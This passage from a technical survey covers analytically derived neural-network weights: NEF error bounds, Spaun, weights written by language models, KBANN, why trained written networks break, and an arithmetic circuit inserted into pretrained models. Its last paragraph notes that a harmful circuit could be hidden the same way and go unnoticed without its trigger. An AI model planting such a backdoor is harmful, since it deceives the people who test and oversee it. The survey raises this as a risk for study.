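The eight-piece network has almost the same weights as the random network, since seven of its eight units have the output weight 1/4 = 2/8, but it is far more accurate because its bends are evenly spaced. The random network's mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, and its typical error at x = 1 is √(1/(3N)). It needs about 22,000 units to reduce that typical error to 1/256, whereas the eight-piece network's error is at most 1/256 everywhere.

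The 1/N rule holds for any number of inputs, because an average of N independent terms has variance V/N, where V is the variance of one term. But V depends on the target and can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Stöckel notes that the number of neurons needed to cover a d-dimensional space in theory grows exponentially with d, and that the number needed for a particular function is hard to predict. According to Nicola and colleagues, solving for the best decoders becomes slow above about 5,000 neurons on an ordinary computer, because it involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column per neuron.

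### Targets with structure

These numbers apply when the designer knows only that the function is smooth. Many useful formulas have a structure that makes them much easier to build.

The easiest case is a sum of functions that each take one input. With six inputs and nine grid points per input, it needs 6 × 9 = 54 grid values instead of 9⁶ = 531,441. In the NEF, separate groups of neurons can compute these functions and feed the same receiving group. Stöckel points out that the addition introduces no further error.

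A sum of single-input functions cannot express how inputs interact. The standard example is exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. To represent it, a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) would have to be larger at (0, 1) and (1, 0) than at (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the values in each pair add up to the same total, f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1), so the first two cannot both be larger than the other two. Applying an increasing function to the sum doesn't help, because it preserves the order.

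Stöckel measured how much each structure can express by fitting three kinds of formula to random functions of two inputs. He built each formula from ten standard polynomials per input. The table gives the root mean squared error, relative to the target's variation, for four targets ranging from smooth to rough.

| Formula | Adjustable numbers | Smoothest | Second | Third | Roughest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
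| Sum of two one-input functions | 20 | 5.4% | 32.4% | 53.1% | 66.4% |
| Product of two such sums | 40 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 43.9% |
| General function of both inputs | 100 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 7.9% |

With six inputs, the same three formulas would have 60, 120 and a million adjustable numbers. A single multiplication therefore adds a lot of expressive power for a small increase in size, at least for smooth targets.

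Multiplication is also easy to build. Gosmann (2015), in *Precise multiplications with the NEF*, found that neurons with encoders along the diagonals multiply two numbers more accurately than neurons with random encoders. The likely reason is that

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

so the product is a difference of two one-input functions, one along each diagonal.

Composition extends construction to more inputs. If a target combines six inputs two at a time, five two-input blocks are enough, with 5 × 81 = 405 grid values. The designer must then use the blocks' Lipschitz constants to check how errors pass from one block to the next. The designer must also know the target's structure beforehand, which an engineer can get from a formula but not from measurements of an unknown function alone.

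### Spaun

The best-known large network built in this way is Spaun, a simulation of 2.5 million neurons presented in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012). It receives 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten or typed characters and responds by drawing with a simulated arm. The same network performs eight tasks, including recognising digits, repeating lists, counting and completing number patterns. The first characters in the input specify the task. Eliasmith and his co-workers used the NEF to compute most of the connection weights by optimisation.

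Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012), in *Spaun*, explain how a slightly smaller version stores a list. Each digit and each position in the list has its own vector. To store a digit, the network combines its vector x with the vector y for its position by circular convolution,

z_k = Σ_j x_j y_(k−j),

where the index k − j wraps around at the end of the vector. It then adds the results for all the digits into a single vector. To recall a digit, it applies an approximate inverse of the same operation.

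Convolution suits the NEF because every output is a sum of products of two numbers. A general function of two 50-entry vectors has 100 inputs and would need 9¹⁰⁰ grid values, but convolution needs at most 2,500 multiplications. Spaun can be so large because its designers broke its target functions into small pieces like these products.

For Spaun's vision, Stewart and colleagues adapted a deep belief network, which learns from examples, instead of deriving the weights analytically. The network compresses each image into 50 numbers, and specified functions then operate on them. Spaun recognises 94% of new handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. Its memory is also approximate, and its recall gets worse as lists get longer. Spaun is good evidence that analytical derivation can produce large systems that work, but it has no worst-case guarantee for any of its eight tasks.

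### The size of a program

Longer programs also need larger networks, but the growth is much slower. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a variant of RASP whose operations are counts and true-or-false tests. It shows that a C-RASP program with m variables fits into a transformer of width 2m + c. The width is essentially the dimension of the residual stream, and c is a constant that does not depend on the program.

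One example from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues checks whether the brackets in a string are balanced. A program can count the opening and closing brackets up to each position, check that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones, and compare the totals at the end. They count nine variables in their program, so a width of 18 plus the constant is enough. A program with 1,000 variables would need a width of about 2,000. Each square weight matrix would then have about four million entries, which is large for a hand-built network but small for a language model.

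A network narrower than this upper bound may be possible. Tracr represents different variables along perpendicular directions. Nearly perpendicular directions would fit many more variables into the same width, but each variable would leak slightly into the others. If two directions overlap by 0.01, reading one variable also picks up a hundredth of the other. The derivation would have to bound the total leakage and include a step that removes it.

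### Facts need storage

A few weights can implement a rule that covers billions of cases, but each unrelated fact adds to the storage a network needs. Storing a million independent facts, each with 1,024 possible answers, takes 10 bits per fact, or 10 million bits in total. A float32 weight holds at most 32 bits, so the network needs at least 312,500 weights, whether someone derives or trains them.

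*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) studied how language models store facts when they can choose the network's design. Three models had to build networks that answer 3,530 four-option school science questions. The models saw ten example questions and could not use gradient training. All three wrote a list of sentences and turned each sentence into one row of a table.

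The first table by Claude Opus 5.5 has 4,288 rows. It groups 361,150 words into 3,368 concepts, so that "bird" and "birds" count as the same, and a typical row has about seven non-zero entries. If k_i is row i, q is the vector of concepts in the question and o_c contains the concepts that option c adds, the main part of the option's score is

s_c = max over i of (k_i · q)(k_i · o_c).

A row therefore supports an option only if it shares concepts with both the question and the option. For "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", the row "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" gives the option "hollow bones" a support of 70. The best rows for the other options give them a support of between 13 and 22.

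This design makes the network easy to inspect, because deleting a row changes about one answer in the whole test on average, and a reader can check each sentence against a textbook. But the table is slow to use because the network scores every row for every question. Ok and Lee also designed a version that looks up a fixed number of rows, which was up to 17 times faster than a transformer of the same size.

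The most accurate written table scored 54.4% after four rounds of improvement, and the small transformers written by the same language model averaged 36.1%. The best small network trained from scratch on 3,358 questions scored 32.7%, but a pretrained language model with 752 million parameters scored 82.1% after training on the same questions. The pretrained model had learned from far more text than anyone could write out as rows. The written table is also only partly specified, because its sentences state what it stores but nobody has a rule that gives the correct answer to every science question.

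Language models are not good at recognising when a network lacks the knowledge a task requires. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested several models on 42 tasks involving other networks' weights. On the six tasks that required writing weights from scratch, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five other tasks concerned edits to existing networks. In some, a fault was blocking a skill the network already had, and a small edit could restore it. In others, the network had never learned what the task required, and the right response was to refuse. Three Claude models scored about 0.49 to 0.50 on these five tasks, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. Marasini and colleagues ran each task only once or twice per model and gave zero to any run flagged by their automatic audit, so the true scores may be higher.

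### Handwritten digits

People recognise handwritten digits easily but cannot state a rule that separates every 4 from every 9. Goworek and colleagues used digit recognition to test whether a language model can write weights without such a rule. GPT-6 Astra had to fill in the weights of a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units in a single reply, without tools or access to the images.

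| Method | Correct on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra, average of three networks | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Gradient training on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

The networks written by the language model classified about half of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, so their weights encode information about what digits look like. The first layer detects strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second compares these features with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The networks recognised between 74% and 86% of the zeros and ones but at most 23% of the nines. The language model was probably not recalling a network from its training data, because the networks it wrote for digits rotated by a quarter turn were just as accurate on those digits, at 49.4%, but got only 18% to 22% of upright digits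 right.

Feedback helps considerably. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 50 attempts to set the 5,994 weights of a convolutional network. After each attempt, the language model received the loss, the accuracy and a table of which digits the network confused, all measured on 10,000 training images. The rules forbade fitting, regression and search. Three runs ended with test accuracies of 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2%, about the same as 50 steps of gradient training.

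Some of the improvement over Astra's networks must come from the different architecture and language model, since the first attempt in the best run already classified 71% of the training images correctly. That run began with hand-drawn templates and added detectors for loops and corners, which raised accuracy to 83% by step 18. Many of the next steps measured properties of the digits, and rebuilding the classifier from those measurements at step 31 raised accuracy to 89%. Each run used between 22 and 27 of its 50 steps for measurement.

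The measurements gave the network information that the language model could not supply from a description. The weights are easier to explain than trained ones because a designer chose each feature for a reason. But they were not derived from a target function, so their accuracy has to be measured by testing, as with a trained network. The network still misclassifies roughly one digit in ten.

### What would a specification of "pedestrian" be?

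Digits are a simple case, with ten classes on a plain background. To derive a network that detects pedestrians for a driver-assistance system, a designer would need an exact target function. The correct answer is easy to define in terms of the world. It is yes if a person on foot is in front of the camera. But the network receives only pixels, so its specification has to give an answer for every possible grid of pixels.

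The designer could list visible features, such as a head above an upright body with two legs. This list would exclude a person whose legs are behind a parked car and include a shop mannequin. More rules would handle these cases, but there would always be others. The digit networks use features of this kind and make many mistakes even with ten symbols.

Another approach is to define the right answer as whatever most human observers would say. This definition may be precise enough in principle, but the designer can apply it only by asking people about particular images. Their answers provide a labelled sample for training and testing, but not a formula from which to derive weights or a statement to prove about all other images.

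A specification is possible when a known program draws the images, as in the unpublished games in which Lehmann tested written networks. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the language models that wrote the networks could read the code that draws it. Lehmann also redrew the games in new styles, with different colours, shapes and orientations. On otherwise comparable levels, the new styles lowered the success of networks written by the four strongest language models by 1 to 8 percentage points, compared with 34 to 79 points for networks trained on example levels. The language models had much more information than the trained networks, which were not given the drawing code. Even so, the result shows that exact rules for perception can work well when the images follow exact rules.

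For a real camera, the drawing program would have to model light, lenses, weather, clothing and everything else that can appear on a street, and a proof would cover only the images the program can produce. Even with a better program, a person and a life-size photograph of that person can produce the same pixels, so no function of a single image can be right in both cases. The specification would have to rule out such photographs or allow either answer.

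Designers can still specify partial properties such as robustness, but a network can be robust without ever reporting a pedestrian. The rule that uses the detector's output is easier to specify. "Brake if the detector reports a pedestrian less than 20 metres ahead" has an exact meaning, and a designer could derive weights for it, but the guarantee would depend on the detector being right.

### Why not leave the function as code?

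If a designer can state a function exactly, an ordinary program can usually compute it. Lehmann's experiments are the best evidence that the program is also the better choice. In these experiments, language models received the source code of 20 game families and had to produce a player for unseen levels. They either set the 57,289 weights of a fixed network or wrote a Python program, and could revise their work up to three times after feedback.

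With feedback, the networks built by the four strongest language models solved 33% to 56% of the episodes, while the programs written by the same models solved 97% to 100%. The gap grew with difficulty. The networks solved 89% of episodes in easy games, 40% in medium ones, 27% in hard ones and none in the single very hard game, while the programs solved at least 96% at every level.

The fixed network was large enough for the task. When Lehmann trained it on all the levels, including the ones he had held back from the language models, it solved 90% of the episodes on those levels. The difficulty seems to be expressing a strategy as weights for a given architecture. When the language models could design their own architecture, their networks solved between 68% and 90%. Even then, programs restricted to similar loops and amounts of computation averaged 91%, against 79% for the networks. Writing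 a successful network also seems to require understanding the game first. In the first attempts, whenever a language model's network solved at least half the episodes of a game, its program for that game did so too.

One good reason to derive weights anyway is to run on hardware that supports only neural networks, such as a neuromorphic chip or a fixed accelerator. But networks are not necessarily faster than ordinary programs. The networks that the language models designed for Lehmann's games typically took 5 to 24 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor, while the Python programs took 0.8 milliseconds.

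Mixed systems provide a stronger reason, because a derived component can sit between learned ones and exchange vectors with them directly, as Spaun's memory does with its learned vision. Ordinary code could often do the same job, but it would have to convert the vectors into symbols and back, which may block the gradients that developers need to train the other parts. A designer might also hope to improve a derived network by training it further, although Lehmann's attempts mostly destroyed what the networks could do.

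Derived networks also serve as test cases for tools that explain networks, which an ordinary program could not do. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr for this purpose. Goworek and colleagues expect that language models could supply more varied and realistic test cases, but add that someone would still have to show that results on written networks carry over to trained ones. Differences in the weights give reason to doubt that they do. Of the written Breakout networks they examined, the best two set only 4% and 6% of their weights, with typical sizes of 10 and 30, while a trained network for a similar task used nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08.

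## What further training does to specified weights

A proof about derived weights applies only to those exact values, so it no longer covers the network after even one training step changes them. Developers may still want to train the network because the specification was incomplete or because the derived part has to work alongside learned ones. The trained network may or may not still behave as specified, and the original proof can't establish which.

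### Rules as initial weights

The KBANN method in Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) derives a network's starting weights from if-then rules, then trains the network on examples. For a rule with P positive conditions, KBANN gives each positive condition a weight of ω and each negated condition a weight of −ω, then subtracts (P − 1/2)ω from the weighted sum. The unit applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the result, z, so its output rises from 0 to 1 as z increases.

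With ω = 4, the rule "A if B, C, D and not E" gives z = 12 − 10 = 2 when it applies, so the unit returns 0.88. If any condition fails, z is at most −2 and the unit returns at most 0.12. These values only approximate 1 and 0, and the errors can build up. If a rule has five conditions that are all conclusions of other rules, five inputs of 0.88 contribute 17.6 in total, less than the 18 to be subtracted, so the unit wrongly returns less than 0.5. Setting ω to 20 would prevent this, because each conclusion would then be 0.99995. But it would also make the rules harder to adjust, because the slope of the logistic curve at these outputs would fall from 0.105 to 0.000045, leaving almost no gradient for training.

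Even with ω = 4, the networks started with confident answers that training could hardly correct. If an output is 0.99 and should be 0, the slope of the squared error is only about 0.01. Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy loss instead, whose slope here is about a hundred times steeper.

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The rules came from the biological literature and matched none of the 53 promoters among 106 examples. After training on 80 examples, the network misclassified 7.5% of new ones, about four percentage points fewer than an ordinary trained network. It came within five points of its final error rate after about 15 examples, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. On a second DNA task, the rules helped when examples were scarce, but with the largest training set the ordinary network did two points better.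 Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from finding a very different solution.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turned the trained network's weights back into rules to find out what it had learned. Their method groups similar weights, replaces each with the group's average, drops groups that don't affect the result and writes rules such as "A if at least 3 of these 4 conditions hold". It assumes that each unit still stands for the same conclusion as before training, which they found was usually true. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network, but the two can disagree on some inputs because the rules omit many small weights. A designer could compile the rules into a new network that is verified by construction, but the proof would cover the extracted rules, not the trained network.

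KBANN's original rules were wrong, so changing them through training was useful. If the derived function is already right, further training can only preserve or damage it.

### One update to a written network

Lehmann tested whether reinforcement learning could improve networks written by language models. He used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the weights after each batch of games towards actions that earned more reward than expected. The 18 starting networks included one from each of three language models for each of six games, and on average they solved about half of the new levels. After 300,000 steps of play with PPO, they solved 1%. Most of the drop had occurred by the first measurement, after 16,000 steps.

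Lehmann then added random noise to the original weights, scaled to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. Noise of one part in ten million reduced success from 51% to 31%, and noise of one part in ten thousand reduced it to 5%. By the first measurement during PPO training, the weights had changed by about one part in ten thousand and success had fallen to 4%. A random change of the same size reduced success to 6%. The direction of PPO's changes therefore made little difference, since almost any change of that size was harmful.

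As a possible remedy, Lehmann told three language models that their networks had to keep working under noise of one part in a thousand. Two succeeded, and their networks tolerated about 10,000 times the noise that halves the success of standard networks. But PPO's first update on these networks was 10 to 100 times larger, and they also failed. The table compares standard and noise-resistant networks from all three language models for the same games.

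| | Standard weights | Noise-resistant weights |
|---|---|---|
| Success as written | 57% | 48% |
| With noise of 1 part in 10,000 | 5% | 45% |
| Typical size of PPO's first update | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| After PPO's first update | 4% | 10% |
| After a random change of the same size | 5% | 14% |

The table measures each update relative to all of a network's weights together, so a few huge weights can make an update look small. Within single matrices, the largest changes were similar for both kinds of network, 1.1% for the standard ones and 1.2% for the resistant ones. That is more than ten times the noise the resistant networks were written to tolerate.

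Gentler training did less damage but brought no improvement. A variant that changed only the non-zero weights and penalised departures from the original behaviour ended at 8% to 10%. Plain gradient descent with very small steps ended at 22% to 25%. None of the 132 combinations of game, language model, training variant and reward produced a network that beat both its starting point and a network trained from ordinary initial weights.

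These results leave open whether written networks can be trained. Most of the starting networks worked in only three or four of the six games, and the main reward came only when a level was completed, which gives the learner little information. PPO also learns by choosing actions at random according to the network's scores, and the written networks played much worse this way. Lehmann did not try training on examples of correct moves.

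### Why small changes do so much damage

Written networks often contain switches made from large weights that cancel. For example, a designer can test whether a decimal number x has reached c with

relu(K(x − c) + 1) − relu(K(x − c)), where K = 1,000,000.

This returns 1 if x is at least c and 0 if x is more than a millionth below c. But if the weight on x in one of the two units changes by 0.1, which is one part in ten million, that unit's value at x = 10 changes by 1, so a switch that should return 1 returns 0 or 2.

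The many weights that are exactly zero also make the networks sensitive to noise. These weights disconnect units from inputs they should ignore, and noise slightly reconnects them all. When Lehmann added noise of one part in ten million only to the non-zero weights, the success rate was 45%, compared with 31% when all the weights received noise. The networks also apply one layer 128 times before each move, so an error that grew by 10% each time would become about 200,000 times larger.

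Switches can also stop training from working at all. Many written networks limit a value to the range from 0 to 1, and outside that range the gradient is zero. Lehmann randomized the weights of 20 networks whose architecture GPT-6 Astra had designed, then trained them. The trained networks solved 1% of the new levels, compared with 89% for the written weights. In nine of the 20 networks, at least 99% of the weights had zero gradient.

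Five of 18 networks in architectures that the language models designed themselves still succeeded under noise of one part in ten thousand, so fragility is not inevitable. Some target functions, however, are difficult in themselves. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that always finds the parity of a string of bits. Parity is hard for transformers because every bit matters, while an attention head that averages n bits gives each only 1/n of the weight. A transformer can therefore become less confident as strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak restored the confidence with layer normalisation, which can magnify small differences but would also magnify an earlier error.

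A later construction, *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025), shows how narrow the margins are. It handles strings without any ones separately, by computing

1/(2n) − (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n.

The result is 1/(2n) if all n bits are zero and −1/(2n) or less otherwise, and the network answers "even" when the result is positive. For n = 1,000, the result is either 0.0005 or at most −0.0005. If training raised it by 0.001, the network would answer "even" for a string containing a single 1. The same shift would not change the answer for strings of 100 bits, where the margin is 0.005. Any fixed shift, however small, causes errors at some length, so the network is no longer guaranteed to be correct at all lengths, even when it is still guaranteed to be correct on short strings.

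Such a solution lies in a sharp minimum of the loss, which gets sharper as the strings get longer. A training step that would be harmless in a wide minimum can move the weights out of this one.

### Losses that favour inexact weights

Very small steps would not solve the problem if the loss itself favoured a different network. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied this with strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They built a small LSTM by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory, and its gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, determine how much of the memory it keeps at each step. In this LSTM, the memory goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. The network made no mistakes on strings with up to 1,500 a's, and Lan and colleagues state that it is correct for any number.

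They also trained networks of the same shape with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one was correct on strings with up to 72 a's, but beyond that it began to accept strings with one b too few. Yet its training loss matched the hand-built network's to three digits, at 0.358, and another trained network that did worse on long strings reached 0.357.

A worse network can have a lower loss because the loss measures the fit to a finite sample. In the strings that Lan and colleagues generated, an a is followed by a b 30% of the time. If the figure in the sample is 31%, a network that predicts 31% has a lower loss than the exact one. Long strings are also so rare that errors on them add almost nothing to the loss.

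Standard penalties against overfitting make the problem worse because they add to the loss when weights are large, and the hand-built network uses weights of 127 to keep its gates almost exactly at 1. With the smallest penalty on squared weights that Lan and colleagues tried, the lowest loss they found near this network was about 37,000, compared with 42 near the best trained one. Reducing the 127 on the gate that preserves the memory to 5 would lower the penalty, but the gate would then keep only 99.3% of the memory per step, leaving about half of the original count after 100 steps.

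A different penalty removes this conflict. Lan and colleagues penalised each weight by the number of bits needed to write it as a fraction, so 0.02234 gets a larger penalty than 127. With this penalty, the hand-built network had the lowest loss in the region they explored. But the number of bits jumps as a weight changes, so gradient descent cannot minimise the penalty.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when gradient descent starts from a solution. They used small recurrent networks for three tasks of this kind, with initial test losses at most 0.8% above the best possible. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the losses were 0.1% to 5.0% above the best possible, a far milder change than the collapse of Lehmann's networks. On the a's and b's, the trained network was still almost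 as good on average, but its weights took more than 5,000 bits to write down instead of 274, because the simple fractions that a proof could have used had become long decimals.

Further training can also change parts of a correct network that the training data does not constrain. Shaw and colleagues, whose compiler ALTA turns programs into transformers, found algorithms that a transformer can express but does not learn from inputs and outputs alone. In some cases, the transformer learned the algorithm when the training data included the program's intermediate steps. In others it still failed, for example because of how it represented positions.

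They explain some of the failures with a theorem. If removing part of a program would not change its results on the training set, some weights in the compiled network can change freely without affecting any prediction on that set. For instance, ALTA's parity program has a rule for a 0 that follows an odd number of 1s. If a 1 appears only at the end of a training string, the program never uses this rule during training. Fitting the training examples then does nothing to preserve the rule's weights, and a routine penalty on large weights would gradually erase them. The resulting errors would appear only on other strings, so the training loss would not reflect them.

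### Freezing the derived part

The simplest way to protect derived weights is to exclude them from training. Towell and Shavlik did this for a few units that expressed definitions, such as "this position contains C or T". Because a definition can't be wrong, training had nothing to improve in those units, but it could still adjust the rules built on them.

*A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim, 2026) applies the idea on a much larger scale. A language model wrote a program that counts patterns in 31.8 billion tokens of text and stores the results in tables. One table, for example, lists the likely next tokens given the previous five. The tables make up 97% of the model's stored data and stay frozen. Gradient descent trains only a transformer with 103 million parameters, which learns how much to rely on each table at each position. On new documents, the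 combined model had a perplexity of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for the same transformer without tables. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the next word.

This is good evidence that frozen and trained weights can work together. But the tables contain statistics about a body of text, not a function that gives correct answers. A proof that every entry matches its count would remain valid after training, but it would not guarantee that the model's predictions are correct, because the trained transformer need not use any table.

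The same limitation applies when the frozen part computes an exact function. The whole output is guaranteed only if the learned part cannot override the frozen part. In the five-unit controller, the scores of the two actions always differ by 5. If a learned component could change each score by at most 2, the difference would still be at least 1 and the controller would always take the specified action. But the learned component could then never change a decision, so such a component is useful only where the specification leaves a choice, such as between two safe actions.

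A penalty for moving away from the original weights is a weaker form of freezing. Towell and Shavlik proposed adding

λ Σ (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

to the loss, where w₀ is a weight's original value. Each term is always less than 1, so a single weight can move any distance at a cost below λ. This keeps most of the network readable, but one changed weight can be enough to break a proof.

### Certifying the changed network

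If training has to change the derived weights, a new certificate can restore the guarantee if the new network still meets the specification. But this check may be much harder than the original one. After one training step, for example, the Sudoku network's weights would no longer match their template, even if its answers were still right. The float-safety theorem would usually no longer apply either, and the developer would then need the general verification tools for trained networks.

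For small changes, the designer can prove in advance how far the weights may move. Suppose that the five-unit controller receives whole numbers from 0 to 9 and that training changes each weight and bias, including the zeros, by at most δ. Each of the first four units then changes by at most (9 + 9 + 1)δ = 19δ. The last unit adds up four such changes. Its own weights also change, and they multiply values that total at most 28. Together with its bias, this comes to

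4 × 19δ + 28δ + δ = 105δ,

ignoring products of two small changes. The output layer multiplies this by 10 and adds about 4δ from its own changes, so the difference between the two scores changes by about 1,054δ. It starts at 5, so every decision stays correct if δ is at most 0.004.

This certificate covers every network within that distance, whatever the training method. But if each step changes each weight by a typical 0.0003, training could use up the margin in about 13 steps. The developer could then certify the current weights and calculate a new margin, or return to the last certified version if the check fails.

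When the specification has changed, it may be better to derive the weights again. Lehmann asked language models to repair networks for two games. Reinforcement learning had trained these networks, but they solved at most 3% of new levels. The two strongest models produced networks that solved between 27% and 96%, while networks given further training solved 1% or less. In 21 of 23 cases, these two models had replaced more than 99.9% of the weights.

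## Specified behaviour inside pretrained networks

The derivations described so far start from inputs with a stated meaning, such as the two features of the five-unit controller. Inside a pretrained language model, derived weights must instead work alongside learned representations, which are vectors whose meaning nobody specified, and learned layers then use the result. A designer can add an exact circuit beside the learned weights or use a formula to change the learned weights themselves. In both cases, the algebra may be exact without guaranteeing the intended behaviour.

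### An arithmetic circuit in a language model

Language models often get long sums wrong. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) inserted arithmetic circuits into two pretrained models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B. The circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, and he calculated their weights without gradient training. When the text contains an expression such as "5284 + 57 =", the circuit produces the digits of the answer, and the pretrained model then continues the text.

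A compiler like Tracr designs the whole network, so it can leave out anything that would interfere with its circuits. Sah had to work with existing designs, which create four obstacles. The models rescale every vector by an unknown factor, encode positions in a way that blurs exact lookups, and have no unused directions in their residual streams, and Qwen uses the same matrix for input and output tokens.

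**Unknown rescaling.** Before each layer, the model divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its entries. A circuit value x therefore reaches the layer as λx, where λ depends on everything else in the stream and can vary by a factor of more than 250. A test for "x is at least 3" would fail if x = 5 arrived as 0.5. The layers also have no biases, so there is no fixed 3 to compare against.

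Sah adds a reference entry r, which is always 1 before the rescaling and λ after it. The ratio of the two entries is still x, so the layer has to divide one by the other. Each of its hidden units passes one weighted sum through the activation function SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e^(−s)) and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. A single such layer cannot remove λ, because its output shrinks at least as fast as λ² when λ approaches zero. It therefore cannot return 1 for "above the threshold" at every scale.

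Many units with different weights can divide, however, because of the identity

(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−e^u r)(−e^u v) du = v/r,

where u runs over all real numbers and r is positive. Substituting t = e^u r turns the integral into v/r times the integral of t/(e^t + 1) from zero to infinity, which is π²/12. Sah replaces the integral with a sum over a grid of units. Unit k uses the weight −e^(0.55k) for both sums, and the output adds the units up with equal weights.

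Most of the total comes from the few units for which e^(0.55k) r is close to 2. SiLU shuts off units with much larger weights, and those with much smaller weights contribute little. If λ makes r and v larger, most of the total comes from units further down the grid instead, and the total hardly changes. A factor of 250 corresponds to a shift of about ten units, since ln(250)/0.55 is about 10. Using a grid instead of the integral changes the result by less than 0.001%, and cutting the grid off at both ends adds a small error that Sah also bounds.

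Testing a threshold takes two layers. The first computes a number p that is almost zero below the threshold and clearly positive above it. The second divides p by itself on the grid, which gives 1 if p is large enough to register on the grid and almost 0 otherwise.

**Position encoding.** To add two numbers, the circuit has to fetch digits from earlier tokens. Granite's attention heads rotate keys and queries by angles that depend on position, so the score for a token at distance δ from the intended one has the form

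S(δ) = Σ w_m cos(δω_m).

With positive weights w_m, wrong tokens score at least 0.61 when the right one scores 1, so they receive much of the attention. Sah makes some weights negative, which keeps the right token's score, S(0), at 1 and lowers a wrong token's score, S(δ), to −0.355 or less at every distance δ from 1 to 1,024. The head also retrieves the other token's reference entry so that a later layer can divide out that token's λ.

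Most of Qwen's layers instead carry a running memory from token to token. Sah sets the decay of this memory so high that it empties at every step, leaving only a short built-in window that reaches three tokens back. Several such layers in a row can reach up to nine tokens back.

Granite's residual stream has 2,560 entries, and the learned part uses every direction in it to some extent. When Sah cleared the least-used directions to make room for the circuit, the arithmetic worked but the model's perplexity rose from 14.3 to 1,743. He therefore widened the stream, by 1,140 entries in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and gave the learned layers zero weights on the new entries.

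The learned and added entries still affect each other through the rescaling, because the root mean square in Granite now covers 3,700 entries instead of 2,560. If the new entries are small, the old ones come out about 1.2 times as large as they should. Multiplying the normalisation weights by √(2560/3700), about 0.83, corrects this. The remaining relative change is at most about half the square of the circuit vector's length divided by the learned vector's length. If the circuit's vector is a hundredth as long as the learned one, the change is at most about 0.005%.

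**Shared embeddings.** Qwen uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token, so marking a digit in the new entries of its input vector also raises that digit's score at the output. Sah writes each mark into two entries and has the final normalisation multiply one by 255 and the other by −255. The two contributions cancel unless the circuit has changed one of the entries.

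### What the circuit achieves and what the proof covers

On 1,200 problems with up to six digits, the Granite circuit produced the correct digits in 99.17% of cases and the Qwen circuit in 100%. Sah compares these results with LoRA, a form of gradient training that adds a small trainable correction to the weight matrices. After training on 12,800 examples, it reached 42.2% on Granite and 61.7% on Qwen. These percentages come from a different set of problems, on which the circuits scored slightly less:

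| Version | Granite, correct | Granite, perplexity | Qwen, correct | Qwen, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 42.1 | 73.7% | 29.8 |
| LoRA | 42.2% | not given | 61.7% | not given |
| Full circuit | 96.7% | 42.1 | 99.7% | 29.8 |
| Gates for one scale only | 8.3% | 43.8 | 20.0% | 1,399.6 |
| No correction for added width | 92.2% | 82.3 | 50.0% | 275.9 |

LoRA made Qwen worse, so this run is weak evidence of what gradient training can do. The last two rows are better evidence for the derivation, because removing a step the algebra requires damages the arithmetic, the language model or both.

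The proof depends on the number format because rounding errors can change a carry. The circuit decides whether to carry a 2 or a 3 by comparing the total with 29.5, so an error below 0.5 doesn't affect the result. For totals up to 81, Sah proves that the error in float32 is below 0.15, or 0.24 if the weights are stored in bfloat16. When the whole model runs in bfloat16, the bound for a total of 81 is 1.43, and it stays below 0.5 only for totals up to 28. Numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart in that format, so rounding the result alone can add an error of 0.25.

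The circuit may still work in bfloat16 despite the bound, and Qwen's made no mistakes on the 1,200 problems. But in Granite, rounding changed about 1% of the carries. Sah can avoid this by running only the circuit in float32. The circuit has fewer than 0.06% as many non-zero weights as the model. With this change, Granite's circuit also got every problem right.

Even in float32, the theorems cover the building blocks rather than the finished language model. They also assume that λ stays within a stated range, but λ depends on the learned part of the stream. A complete proof would need to bound the size of the learned vector for every text the model might receive.

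The circuit has few side effects when there is nothing to calculate. Sah tried to provoke false alarms with 11,134 texts, and the circuit stayed off in all of them. The models' scores on 4,392 reasoning questions did not fall. But Sah points out that someone could hide a harmful circuit in the same way, and ordinary tests would reveal it only if they happened to include its trigger.

### Compiled and distilled components

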